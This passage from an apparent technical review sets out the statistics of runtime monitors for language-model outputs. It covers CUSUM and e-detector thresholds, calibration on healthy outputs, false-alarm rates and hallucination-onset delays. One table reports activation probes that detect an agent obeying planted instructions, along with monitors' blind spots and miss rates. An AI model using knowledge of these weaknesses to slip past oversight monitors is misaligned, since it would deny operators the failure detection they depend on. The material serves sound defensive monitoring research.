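Average run length alone doesn't determine that chance. A rule that raises an alarm at the first token of one healthy output in ten, and otherwise at token 100,000, has an average run length of 90,000. It still interrupts 10% of healthy outputs, even short ones. An e-detector can't behave like this. Stop it at the alarm or at token $m$, whichever comes first. The expected total is then at most $m$, and it is at least $A$ whenever the alarm has come, so

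$$P(\tau\le m)\le \frac{m}{A},$$

a bound that Saha and Ramdas state for their detectors too. For a 5% limit on outputs of up to 500 tokens, the threshold is $500/0.05 = 10{,}000$. A healthy answer that ends after 100 tokens then has at most a 1% chance of being interrupted.

In the invented example, reaching 10,000 takes about 18 failing tokens. An operator who knew both score distributions exactly could lower the CUSUM threshold to 7.3 nats and detect the failure in 15, so the proven limit delays detection by about three tokens.

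When the length has no known maximum, restarts can have weights. Shin and colleagues point out that if the gambler who arrives at token $s$ starts with $\pi_s$ instead of one unit, and the weights add up to at most one, the total is itself an e-process. An alarm at $1/\alpha$ then limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Saha and Ramdas use weights proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s\,(1+\ln s)^2},$$

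which shrink slowly enough that the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the onset position. In the example with a 5% limit, a failure at token 200 takes about 25 tokens to detect, if we count only the gambler who arrives at the onset.

For a known maximum of $m$ tokens, the simplest choice gives every gambler a weight of $1/m$. The weighted total reaches $1/\alpha$ exactly when the unweighted total reaches $m/\alpha$, so this rule is the same as the e-detector above. With a maximum of 500 tokens, equal weights give shorter delays than decreasing weights for failures after roughly the first 20 tokens. With a maximum of 32,000, the equal-weight threshold rises to 640,000 and the delay to about 27 tokens, and decreasing weights give shorter delays for failures in roughly the first 390 tokens. Equal weights therefore suit short answers with a firm token limit, while decreasing weights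 suit a model that may write for a very long time but usually stops early. For a monitor that runs continuously across many outputs, it is better to limit how often false alarms occur than to limit the probability of ever raising one, because the second kind of limit makes later failures take longer and longer to detect.

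## Setting the threshold on healthy outputs

A threshold based on Ville's inequality is valid only if the assumed limit on the average healthy score is correct. An operator who cannot supply such a limit can instead run the monitor on a collection of healthy outputs, record the statistic's highest value on each, and choose a threshold that few of those values reach. This works for any statistic, including a single score, a CUSUM or an e-process, as long as later healthy outputs resemble the ones used for calibration.

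### The highest value in each output

Let $W_t^{(i)}$ be the statistic at token $t$ of healthy output $i$. Whether a threshold $h$ causes an alarm on that output depends only on the highest value,

$$M_i = \max_t W_t^{(i)},$$

because the statistic reaches $h$ somewhere in the output exactly when $M_i \ge h$. The operator sorts the $n$ maxima and places $h$ just above the $k$-th highest, so that at most $k-1$ of the calibration outputs raise an alarm.

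Suppose a new healthy output is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ outputs is equally probable. Without ties, its maximum is then equally likely to hold any of the $n+1$ ranks. It can cause an alarm only by exceeding the $k$-th highest calibration maximum, which puts it among the top $k$ of all $n+1$. Therefore

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to calibrate alarms for agents and shows that ties can only make it more cautious. With 19 healthy outputs, a threshold just above the highest maximum gives a limit of 1/20, or 5%. With fewer than 19, no finite threshold meets a 5% limit.

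The proof holds even if neighbouring token scores within an output are strongly correlated, as Itkin's were, because each output contributes only one number. Dependence between outputs does matter, because the operator learns much less about new prompts from ten answers to the same prompt than from ten answers to different ones.

### Three alarms in 62 outputs

Ettifouri and colleagues chose a threshold of 11.43 for their windowed repetition monitor, at which 3 of 62 healthy outputs (4.8%) raised an alarm. If the threshold is exactly the third-highest maximum among those outputs and there are no ties, the probability of an alarm on a new healthy output is 3/63, also 4.8%. If the threshold lies anywhere between the third- and fourth-highest maxima, the probability is at most 4/63, or 6.3%.

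So few outputs leave the true rate very uncertain. The exact 95% binomial interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\sum_{i=3}^{62}\binom{62}{i}p_L^i(1-p_L)^{62-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{62}{i}p_U^i(1-p_U)^{62-i} = 0.025.$$

The solutions are 1.0% and 13.5%. Three alarms in 62 are therefore compatible with interrupting one healthy output in 100 or one in seven.

That interval treats the threshold as fixed in advance, but Ettifouri and colleagues chose it using the same 62 outputs. Gao (2026) accounts for this choice in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an audit of alarms based on model activations. If the outputs are independent and an alarm requires a value above the $r$-th highest of the $n$ outputs' maxima, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta$(r,\,n-r+1)$ distribution, or is lower if there are ties. For $r=3$ and $n=62$, the mean rate is 4.8%, but about one calibration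 set in 20 would give a threshold with a true rate above 9.8%.

An operator who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% must use a stricter standard. The most cautious finite threshold is the highest of the $n$ maxima from the healthy outputs. Its true rate exceeds 5% only if all $n$ outputs fell in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has probability $0.95^n$. This probability first drops below 5% at $n = 59$, so the operator needs at least 59 independent healthy outputs. The table compares the two standards for a 5% limit.

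| Healthy outputs | Maximum to exceed, 5% on average | Maximum to exceed, 5% with 95% confidence | Average false-alarm rate of the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 3rd highest | highest | 1.6% |
| 100 | 5th highest | 2nd highest | 2.0% |
| 372 | 18th highest | 12th highest | 3.2% |

With a small calibration set, guaranteeing the extra confidence uses up most of the false-alarm allowance, so the monitor misses failures that a better-calibrated one would catch at the same nominal limit.

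### False alarms per token and per output

A rate per output is not interchangeable with a rate per token. Itkin's outputs averaged about 120 tokens. If each healthy token independently has probability $p$ of setting off an alarm, the probability of at least one alarm in such an output is

$$1-(1-p)^{120}.$$

A false-alarm rate of 1% per token interrupts 70% of healthy outputs, and a rate of 0.1% interrupts 11%. To interrupt only 5% of healthy outputs, the per-token rate $p$ must be about 0.043%, or one false alarm per 2,340 tokens.

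Real false alarms cluster, so the formula can be badly wrong. Gao notes that without any assumption about dependence, the rate per output can lie anywhere between $p$ and $120p$ (capped at 1), which is 0.1% to 12% for $p = 0.1\%$. If false flags came in runs of ten tokens, only about 1.2% of outputs would contain one. Taking the maximum over each output avoids the conversion because it measures the rate per output directly.

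The same problem recurs if an operator counts false alarms per task, because a user may ask for ten answers during one task. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of such tasks would be interrupted. The operator can fix this by taking the maximum over the whole task, as Gao does when an agent makes ten attempts.

### A single threshold compared with E-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues tested how well simple calibration works on language models. Their monitor takes a safety score from a verifier and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a level $\lambda$, without adding up evidence from earlier scores.

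They set $\lambda$ in two ways. Conformal risk control limits the false-alarm rate on average over calibration sets. It chooses the highest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of the $n$ healthy calibration outputs that raise an alarm and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. If $j$ of them do, the left side is $(j+1)/(n+1)$, which is the earlier rank bound with $k=j+1$.

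The alternative, high-probability control, requires the true rate to be at most $\varepsilon$ for all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues calculate an upper confidence limit for the rate at each $\lambda$ and choose the highest $\lambda$ whose limit stays below $\varepsilon$. Their limit, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, works for any loss between 0 and 1. Because an alarm either happens or doesn't, a limit based on exact binomial probabilities would also work and is never looser. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses exact binomial limits for both false alarms and missed failures.

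The experiments covered three kinds of failure:

| Data | Failure | Outputs | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | wrong final answer | solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% correct) and Mistral-7B (26% correct) | a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that scores each step |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | a successful attempt to elicit harm | conversations of several turns | Llama Guard, a safety classifier, run after each turn |
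| FineHarm | harmful response | single responses | a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to judge each token |

The comparison method was E-valuator, with either its fixed $1/\alpha$ threshold or a threshold set on held-out successful outputs. The second version also calibrates on maxima, using the estimated density ratio as the statistic.

All the calibrated thresholds kept false alarms within their limits, but E-valuator's fixed threshold exceeded them on Mistral's solutions. The fixed threshold caught the most wrong answers at low limits, but the comparison is unfair because of those excess false alarms. With high-probability control, the simple threshold and the calibrated E-valuator caught similar shares of the wrong answers. With the same simple score, conformal control caught more wrong answers than high-probability control, as expected given its less cautious threshold.

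On the harmful-content data, the better method depended on the verifier. Simple thresholds caught the most failures on FineHarm, where the verifier was trained for exactly this task and detection was close to 100%. The calibrated E-valuator caught the most on Red Teaming, although detection stayed below 80%. The verifier there, Llama Guard, was not trained to judge unfinished conversations, and combining its scores over several turns may have recovered some of the evidence that a single score missed.

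The simple thresholds also raised their alarms sooner. On MATH they stopped wrong solutions about halfway through, while E-valuator's alarms came much later. However, Schirmer and colleagues measure delay as the share of the output read before an alarm, averaged over detected failures only. E-valuator detected more of the wrong solutions, and the errors in those extra cases may have come late. They also measure delay from the start of the output rather than from the point where it goes wrong, so an early alarm improves the score even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

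The choice of score affected detection more than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's score for Mistral's solutions with the lowest token log-probability in each step, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at a 30% false-alarm limit. All four monitors lost power, and a good threshold could not make up for the less informative score.

The same procedure can limit missed failures instead. The operator calibrates on failing outputs and chooses the smallest $\lambda$ that catches the required share of them. On MATH, this kept the miss rate within the chosen limits, but at low limits the false-alarm rate was high, especially on Claude's solutions. A single threshold can limit both misses and false alarms only if the score separates failing outputs from healthy ones well enough.

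### What calibration did for the repetition detector

Calibration can fail before the operator sets the alarm threshold. The e-CUSUM detector in the earlier paper by Ettifouri and colleagues adds up how far its score, a mixture of repetition and uncertainty, exceeds a baseline $\mu_0$. They tested it on 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K with full-precision and compressed versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

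The first baseline was 0.15, but healthy outputs had a mean score of 0.23, so the sum rose on average even when the answer was sound. If each bet were half the gambler's wealth ($\lambda = 0.5$), the sum would gain about 0.04 nats per healthy token and reach the level for a nominal 5% limit, $\ln 20 \approx 3$, after roughly 80 tokens. The answers averaged about 1,000 tokens. The detector raised alarms on 93–95% of outputs, and a flagged output was no more likely to be bad than any other.

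Ettifouri and colleagues then raised the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile of healthy token scores, and rescored the same texts. Precision is the share of alarms that fall on bad outputs, and 38% of all outputs were bad.

| Model version | Precision | Bad outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 61% | 46% |
| Full precision | 57% | 56% |

Alarms were now somewhat informative, but about 20% of healthy outputs still raised one, four times the nominal 5%. The percentile describes individual tokens, but an output raises an alarm if its accumulated sum exceeds the limit at any point. Setting the threshold from the highest sum in each healthy output would have controlled this rate directly, but would probably have caught fewer bad outputs. Ettifouri and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not keep the calibration and evaluation outputs strictly separate, so the rate on new outputs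 could be even higher.

The precision of about 60% also depends on how often this small model fails. If only 5% of outputs were bad and the detector still caught 46% of them and flagged 20% of the healthy ones, about 11% of its alarms would be correct. Precision falls as failures become rarer, even when the false-alarm rate per healthy output stays the same.

### Thresholds that depend on position

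Healthy scores can change over the course of an output. At the start, a repetition score has little earlier text to compare against, and a verifier may give a less confident score because the solution has only just begun. With one fixed threshold, most false alarms may come from the positions where healthy scores run highest, and a failure elsewhere has to push the score further above its healthy level to trigger an alarm.

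The later monitor by Ettifouri and colleagues compares each window only with healthy windows from a similar position. If the reference set $C$ for that position contains $|C|$ scores, the new score $s$ gets the tail probability

$$q = \frac{1 + \#\{u \in C : u \ge s\}}{|C|+1}.$$

A small $q$ means that few healthy windows at that position scored as high. The monitor converts $q$ into a betting factor by averaging $\gamma q^{\gamma-1}$ over $\gamma = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5$ and $0.7$. If $q$ were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever came before, the factor would have mean one. For example, $q=0.5$ gives a factor of 0.56, while $q=0.01$ gives 5.4. The monitor adds the logarithms of these factors with a CUSUM reset.

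The number of reference scores limits how much evidence one window can provide. With 62 scores at a position, $q$ can't fall below 1/63, so a window can add at most about 1.39 nats. Even if every window scored worse than all its references, the monitor would need nine windows to reach the threshold of 11.43. Those nine overlapping windows cover 320 tokens.

Comparing by position doesn't make the betting factors valid, because neighbouring windows share half their tokens, so one unusual passage lowers $q$ several times in a row. Ettifouri and colleagues therefore claim no theoretical guarantee. Only long outputs reach late positions, so the reference scores there may describe how a model behaves on hard problems rather than how healthy text usually looks at that point.

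An alternative is to let the threshold itself vary. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* describes a band that some robot monitors use. In simplified form, the operator estimates the average healthy statistic $m(t)$ and its spread $v(t)$ at each position, and raises an alarm when

$$W_t \ge m(t) + c\,v(t).$$

To choose $c$, the operator computes the highest value of $(W_t - m(t))/v(t)$ in each healthy output and ranks these maxima as before. The $k/(n+1)$ bound still holds if $m$ and $v$ come from outputs that are not in the ranking.

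Suppose the healthy statistic averages 1 at token 20 with a spread of 0.5, and 4 at token 400 with a spread of 1.5. A threshold set $c = 3$ spreads above the average is 2.5 at token 20 and 8.5 at token 400. With a fixed threshold of 8.5, the statistic would have to rise much further to trigger an alarm for an early failure. The varying threshold can keep the same overall false-alarm rate while spreading false alarms more evenly along the output.

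### When later outputs differ from the calibration set

The rank bound fails if the new outputs come from a different distribution, and a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tests this with 100-turn dialogues in which the model tracks quantities such as budgets or stock. In the relevant condition, each request contained a verified summary of the current state instead of the conversation so far, so accuracy changed mainly when the experimenter made the questions harder.

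The study's alarm rules were developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM on average accuracy over the latest 20 turns detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on logical coherence detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but of the 12 dialogues where the difficulty stayed constant, it also raised alarms in 6 with Llama and 3 with Gemma.

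Detection was poor partly because the rule could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version of the CUSUM without this restriction, again with its threshold set on GPT-4o-mini, detected 14 of 18 changes on Llama and 15 on Gemma. But it raised false alarms in 3 of 12 stable dialogues on Llama, compared with 0 of 12 on GPT-4o-mini.

These samples are too small to measure a 5% false-alarm rate. With no alarms in $n$ stable dialogues, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 22% for $n=12$. The threshold may already have been too low on GPT-4o-mini, even though the problem only showed up as three alarms on Llama. Either way, the operator would need a larger calibration sample from each model.

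A threshold may not control false alarms if the calibration outputs are not actually healthy. In the study, when the prompt included the full conversation history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% after the first 20 turns, even in the dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour, where the questions never became harder. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold kept alarms on those dialogues below 5%.

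A less visible version of this problem may explain why the monitor by Ettifouri and colleagues raised so few alarms on Omni-MATH. When they recalibrated it for this harder set, the threshold rose from 11.43 to 47.69, and interventions fell from 22.6% of outputs on the original mathematics problems to 4.6%. The new threshold allowed 14 alarms in 299 calibration outputs, which came from 300 development problems. The model solved about 17% of the test problems, so most of the calibration outputs were probably wrong answers. If 5% of all calibration outputs exceed a threshold, about 5% of similar outputs will too, however many are failures. Ettifouri and colleagues acknowledge that conservative calibration, as well as the model's lack of ability, could explain why the monitor didn't help on this set.

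A threshold that transfers well on average can still raise false alarms more often for some users than for others. In Gao's tests of an agent under attack, one monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms raised them on 2.7% of all healthy cases but on 14.3% of those that used Slack, the workplace messaging tool. The sample was small, with only two false alarms, both in Slack cases. An operator who needs the limit to hold for each kind of task has to calibrate each kind separately. This takes at least 59 healthy cases of each kind to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is no more than 5%.

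### Good ranking without usable alarms

A score can rank failures above healthy outputs very well and still produce poor alarms. AUROC averages over all pairs of one failure and one healthy output, while a threshold that interrupts at most 5% of healthy outputs depends on the few that score highest. Suppose 6% of healthy outputs score above every failure and the rest score below every failure. The AUROC is 0.94, but the threshold catches no failures.

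Huang and colleagues tested their monitor's ranking and alarms on agents performing four sets of tasks. After each step, the monitor estimates whether the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. The table gives results for a three-step horizon and a nominal 10% false-alarm limit. AUPRC measures ranking, where a perfect score is 1 and the chance score equals the share of positive cases. The last column gives the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over failed runs, with misses counted as zero.

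| Tasks | AUPRC (chance) | False alarms | Failed runs caught | Run remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.84 (0.30) | 7.4% | 51% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 0.70 (0.09) | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 0.59 (0.09) | 9.0% | 74% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.56 (0.07) | 9.5% | 96% | 22.4% |

The monitor has its highest AUPRC on WebArena, but it catches the fewest failures there and leaves the least time to act. The high AUPRC is partly due to positive cases being more common on WebArena, which raises AUPRC even for a random score. WebArena runs average about nine steps, so the 3.5% of the run left after an alarm is about a third of a step. When Huang and colleagues trained the monitor to predict eventual failure instead, its alarms on WebArena left 40% of the run and caught 66% of failures.

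The false-alarm rate on τ²-Bench exceeded 10% for every horizon and every training run, but this is weaker evidence against the calibration than it seems. All the training runs shared one set of 718 successful runs for calibration and another set of 718 for testing. With samples of that size, the test rate would fall between about 7% and 13% in 95% of splits by chance alone. The highest rate, 13.1%, is at the edge of that range.

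A high detection rate can be equally misleading. One comparison method, which measures how unusual an agent's counts of different actions are, caught every failed run on three of the four sets. But its alarms came too late to save much, with only 4–8% of the run remaining.

Gao's results for probes on model activations show a wider gap between ranking and detection. The thresholds are meant to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit. The last two columns each give the false-alarm rate in the test, then the share of positive cases caught.

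| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes user request, probe and text | 0.96 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Model refusal, probe and text | 0.93 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Agent obeys planted instructions, probe on last token | 0.80 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Agent obeys planted instructions, probe on average activation | 0.92 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| Web agent fails its task, probe on last token | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

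For the web-agent result, Gao had only 23 independent healthy calibration cases, fewer than the 29 that a 10% limit requires, so the rule could not set a finite threshold. Without one, the monitor can never raise an alarm, so reporting zero false alarms for it would be meaningless.

For high-stakes requests and refusals, the healthy samples were large enough, but some healthy cases scored as high as many of the positive ones. More calibration data would allow a less cautious threshold but would not remove this overlap. Adding a probe to a monitor that reads only text still raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals.

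For the agent that received planted instructions, a threshold set on 100 healthy calibration cases with a 10% false-alarm limit produced 14 false alarms in 75 healthy test cases. If both sets came from the same distribution, 14 or more would occur with probability 0.0017. The test used different user tasks from the calibration, and these apparently gave higher healthy scores. The average-activation probe avoided false alarms, but at the 5% limit it missed all 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions. Its AUROC of 0.92 measures performance on individual attempts, while the threshold applies to the highest score over ten attempts, so the AUROC and the miss rate measure different things.

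Developers who select a probe by AUROC may therefore choose the wrong one. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically to separate cases at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%. Developers evidently need to test the training objective at the threshold the operator will use, on outputs that were not used to choose the objective or the threshold.

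## How many tokens pass between the first error and the alarm

Even a well-calibrated monitor can raise the alarm too late to help. Itkin's study of hallucination onset measures the delay from the first hallucinated token in an output to the first alarm, and leaves out later hallucinated passages. It uses the 2,700 test outputs of RAGTruth, in which models answer questions from documents, summarise articles or turn data into prose. Human annotators marked every passage that the source contradicts or doesn't support, and found at least one in 943 outputs.

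Itkin's fastest monitor took an average of 11.5 tokens to catch an onset, but it caught only 24% of them. These "tokens" are probably whole words, because the onset study uses the same features as Itkin's companion paper, which labels words and adds up the log-probabilities of the pieces that make up each one. The delay would be somewhat longer if counted in the model's own tokens.

### A chain with two states

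Itkin treats the labels as a Markov chain, in which each label depends only on the one before it. A faithful token is followed by a hallucinated one with probability $p = 0.0044$, and a hallucinated token is followed by another with probability $q = 0.907$. Both figures come from counting pairs of neighbouring labels in the training outputs. Under this model, a faithful stretch would last about 227 tokens on average and a hallucinated one about 11. Since outputs average about 126 tokens, most would end before the first hallucinated token.

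The chain is a simplification. In the companion paper, Itkin counts 13,277 hallucinated passages in the whole dataset, and 51% of them are at most five words long. A chain with that paper's persistence of 0.902 would give 40%. The dataset also contains a few very long passages, and the standard deviation of the lengths is 14.8 words, whereas the chain implies 9.7. A monitor with a delay of 11.5 tokens would raise its alarm too late for passages of up to 11 words, which make up clearly more than half of the total. Itkin still counts such an alarm as a detection, because any first alarm between the onset and the end of the output qualifies.

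The chain also provides a rule for updating the probability $\pi_t$ that token $t$ is hallucinated. If $L_t$ is the likelihood ratio of the features at that token, and the features depend only on the current state, then

$$\tilde\pi_t = p(1-\pi_{t-1}) + q\,\pi_{t-1}, \qquad \log\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t} = \log\frac{\tilde\pi_t}{1-\tilde\pi_t} + \log L_t.$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives Shiryaev's rule, in which a failure never ends. The second equation adds each token's evidence to the log-odds carried over from earlier tokens, much as CUSUM adds evidence to its running total. It also has something like CUSUM's reset, because $\tilde\pi_t$ can't fall below $p$. The carried-over log-odds therefore can't fall below $\ln(0.0044/0.9956) \approx -5.4$, however long the text has been healthy.

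Suppose $\pi$ is zero just before the onset and each hallucinated token contributes 3.5 nats, Itkin's estimate of the average evidence in the 33 features. Then $\pi$ rises to 13% at the first hallucinated token and 82% at the second. At the 0.78 nats per token that Itkin's recurrent network achieves, $\pi$ takes seven tokens to pass 50%. Lorden's bound gives a similar delay for the full 3.5 nats, $\ln(100)/3.5 \approx 1.3$ tokens at a run length of 100. Itkin treats 1.3 tokens as the minimum delay for any monitor that uses these features.

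### How a recurrent network comes to act as a CUSUM

To apply the update rule directly, an operator would need $L_t$, which depends on the joint distribution of 33 features in both kinds of text. Itkin first approximated it by fitting a separate normal distribution to each feature, then ran a CUSUM on the resulting likelihood ratio. The delay was about 41 tokens. Extra features made the method worse because each one added modelling error.

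A recurrent network works without an explicit model. It keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and computes a new state from the old one and the latest features. Itkin's network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with two layers of 64 numbers each. Its gates are learned weights that determine how much of the old state to keep. At each token it outputs $\hat p_t$, the estimated probability that this token is hallucinated.

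Itkin trained the network with cross-entropy, a penalty that is lowest on average when the output equals the true probability given everything so far. If the chain describes the labels correctly, that probability is $\pi_t$. A well-trained network therefore has to learn something close to the update rule, including how much evidence each token adds and how quickly old evidence should fade, and in this sense it acts as a learned CUSUM. Training doesn't guarantee this solution, and with limited data the network will only approximate it.

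An operator can raise the alarm as soon as $\hat p_t$ passes a threshold. Itkin also tested an explicit CUSUM on the network's log-odds,

$$W_t = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{\hat p_t}{1-\hat p_t} - k\right),$$

where $k$ is the midpoint between the average healthy and hallucinated values. This version partly counts the same evidence twice, because $\hat p_t$ already reflects earlier tokens.

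### Delays and missed onsets

Itkin adjusted each monitor's threshold to give the same average run length to false alarm. Each cell below gives the mean delay in tokens among detected onsets, followed by the share of onsets detected. Neither classifier has a recurrent state. The boosted trees can combine features non-linearly, while the linear classifier only takes a weighted sum.

| Monitor | Run length 50 | Run length 100 | Run length 200 |
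|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 30.7, 35% | 30.8, 31% | 35.9, 20% |
| Boosted trees | 14.4, 38% | 17.9, 40% | 21.4, 33% |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 11.2, 26% | 13.4, 30% | 14.0, 27% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 9.0, 19% | 11.5, 24% | 13.3, 32% |

The fastest monitor at a run length of 100 also misses the most onsets. Itkin summarises the results as every detector catching under a third of onsets, but the boosted trees caught 40%. Itkin's other average charges each miss with all the tokens remaining after the onset. If a monitor detects a share $r$ of onsets with mean delay $d$, and the outputs it misses have $m$ tokens left on average, this figure is

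$$r\,d + (1-r)\,m.$$

It lies between 56 and 66 tokens for all the realistic monitors at this run length. The recurrent CUSUM's detections contribute $0.24 \times 11.5 \approx 2.8$ tokens, and the rest comes from misses. Differences in speed among detected onsets therefore barely affect the total.

In the table, the recurrent CUSUM detects 19% of onsets at a run length of 50 and 32% at 200, although the longer run length requires a higher threshold. A higher threshold can only delay or prevent an alarm, but it can still raise the detection rate because Itkin counts an output as missed if the first alarm comes before the onset. At least 13% of the failing outputs must have had such a premature alarm at the lower threshold. Many of the misses at a run length of 100 are therefore probably early alarms as well, and an operator who stops at the first alarm would have interrupted those outputs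 before the marked error.

The delays are probably shorter than they would be for a live monitor, which has to wait for the end of a sentence to get its entailment score. If an error begins at the fifth word of a 25-word sentence, the score arrives 20 words later, yet Itkin's features assign it to every word in the sentence. This could help or hurt detection, because the same score can also set off an alarm at the start of the sentence, before the first hallucinated word.

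### What a run length of 100 allows

A run length of 100 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 1% per token. If false alarms were evenly spread, that rate would interrupt roughly 70% of these healthy outputs. A run length of 200, the longest in the table, would still interrupt nearly half. To interrupt only 5%, the monitors would need a run length of well over 2,000, and they would presumably detect far fewer onsets.

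False alarms may well be less evenly spread than this. Itkin joined all the healthy outputs into one stream and counted alarms, resetting the statistic after each one. That stream has about 220,000 tokens, so a run length of 100 means about 2,200 alarms. If a difficult output typically caused five alarms in a row, only about 440 of the 1,757 healthy outputs, or 25%, would have any. Such clustering is plausible because neighbouring scores are strongly correlated, but even 25% would be too many for most uses.

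With false alarms this common, some detections will be coincidences. Suppose a monitor ignores the text and raises an alarm at each token with probability 1%. In an output of 126 tokens with the onset at token 50, it has a 61% chance of raising no alarm before the onset, and then a 53% chance of raising one in the remaining 76 tokens. It would "detect" about 32% of such onsets, with a mean delay of about 33 tokens, or about 62 tokens if each undetected onset counts as a 76-token delay. The linear classifier detected 31% with a mean delay of 30.8 tokens.

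How closely the random monitor matches the linear classifier depends on where the onset falls. If the onset is at token 30, the random monitor would detect 46% with a mean delay of 40 tokens. If it is at token 70, the monitor would detect 21% with a mean delay of about 26. So the calculation doesn't prove the linear classifier is useless, but the classifier's published averages are not good evidence that it reacts to hallucinations at all. A random monitor also scores within the 56–66 range when misses are penalized, so that measure is a poor way to tell these monitors apart.

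The recurrent CUSUM does better than chance. With the onset at token 50, the random monitor would catch about 13% of onsets in the first 24 tokens, with a mean delay of about 11.5 tokens. The recurrent CUSUM catches 24% with the same mean delay. A random control run on the same outputs, with the same run length, would give a more reliable comparison.

### Where the speed comes from

Itkin changed one part of the monitor at a time to test whether the recurrent network's memory explained the drop from 30.8 tokens to 11.5. The intervals come from resampling the outputs 1,000 times.

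| Change | Mean delay, tokens | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier to boosted trees | 30.8 to 17.9 | 12.9 (8.8 to 17.0) |
| Adding a CUSUM to the trees' score | 17.9 to 13.4 | 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1) |
| Replacing the trees with the recurrent network | 13.4 to 11.5 | 1.9 (−1.0 to 4.7) |

About two-thirds of the improvement comes from a better score for each token and about a quarter from adding up the scores. The network's memory contributes little beyond that, and the interval for its contribution includes zero. Itkin got similar results after retraining the monitors from five random starting points. Adding up the scores saved 3.4 tokens on average, and the network saved 0.9. Adding up the scores also saved about 4.5 tokens for the linear classifier.

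When Itkin trained the same network on shuffled tokens, its delay with CUSUM was 15.6 tokens, so the network uses word order. But the boosted trees with a CUSUM had a delay of 13.4 tokens without learned memory, which suggests that an operator can get most of the speed from a simpler model.

The first step in the table overstates how much can be detected from a single token. In the companion paper, Itkin notes that 12 of the 33 features already include context, such as the share of new words over the last 5, 10 or 20 tokens, so the boosted trees receive a summary of recent text at every token. Some of what Itkin attributes to a better score therefore comes from accumulating information across tokens, which is already built into the features.

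A second problem is that the monitors detect different onsets. At a run length of 100, the boosted trees with a simple threshold caught about 377 onsets and the recurrent CUSUM about 226. If the trees caught those same 226 just as quickly, and the other 151 with an average delay of about 27 tokens, their overall average would still be 17.9. The recurrent CUSUM would look faster only because it missed the slow cases. The intervals in the table don't account for this, but comparing delays only on outputs where both monitors detected the onset would.

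### The missing information

Itkin attributes the remaining gap to the score using only part of the evidence in the features. For normally distributed increments with healthy mean $-m$, hallucinated mean $+m$ and healthy standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the rate of useful evidence is $2m^2/\sigma_0^2$, so it depends only on the ratio $m/\sigma_0$. This ratio was 0.41 for the linear classifier and 0.66 for the recurrent network. The network's measured rate was 0.78 nats per token, while the features contained an estimated 3.5, about 4.5 times as much. To use all 3.5 nats, the network's ratio would have to double to about 1.32.

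The shortfall raises the delay from the 1.3-token floor to the 5.9 tokens predicted for independent scores. The further rise to 11.5 tokens has other causes, including the strong correlation between scores.

Itkin tried several ways to recover the missing evidence. Isotonic regression, which stretches some parts of the scale more than others while keeping the ranking, raised the rate by only 12%, to 0.87 nats. The other attempts changed the features, the training or the way of accumulating evidence:

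| Attempt | Delay with misses charged, before and after |
|---|---|
| Adding contradictions between the answer and five resampled answers | 51.3 to 52.6 |
| Penalising variation in the score on healthy text | 55.4 to 54.9 |
| Accumulating the best linear combination of the hidden state | 56.3 to 56.2 |
| Searching for the most plausible change in the hidden state | 56.3 to 66.1 |

The resampling test used only outputs from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so its starting value is lower. The new feature seemed to add 0.83 nats of evidence, but the retrained network did not use it. The estimate is doubtful because the same method gave a change of −0.59 nats when Itkin added random features instead, and extra features can't reduce the true amount of evidence. An error of that size is not much smaller than the supposed gain.

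The penalty on variation failed because it reduced $m$ almost in proportion to $\sigma_0$. At the setting in the table, $\sigma_0$ fell from 1.12 to 0.59, but the ratio rose only from 0.564 to 0.579. A second objective, which rewarded the separation directly, made training collapse and reversed the score. In the last attempt, the monitor tracked changes in 64 directions at once. Healthy text then produced more large values by chance, which required a higher threshold and reduced detection to 22%.

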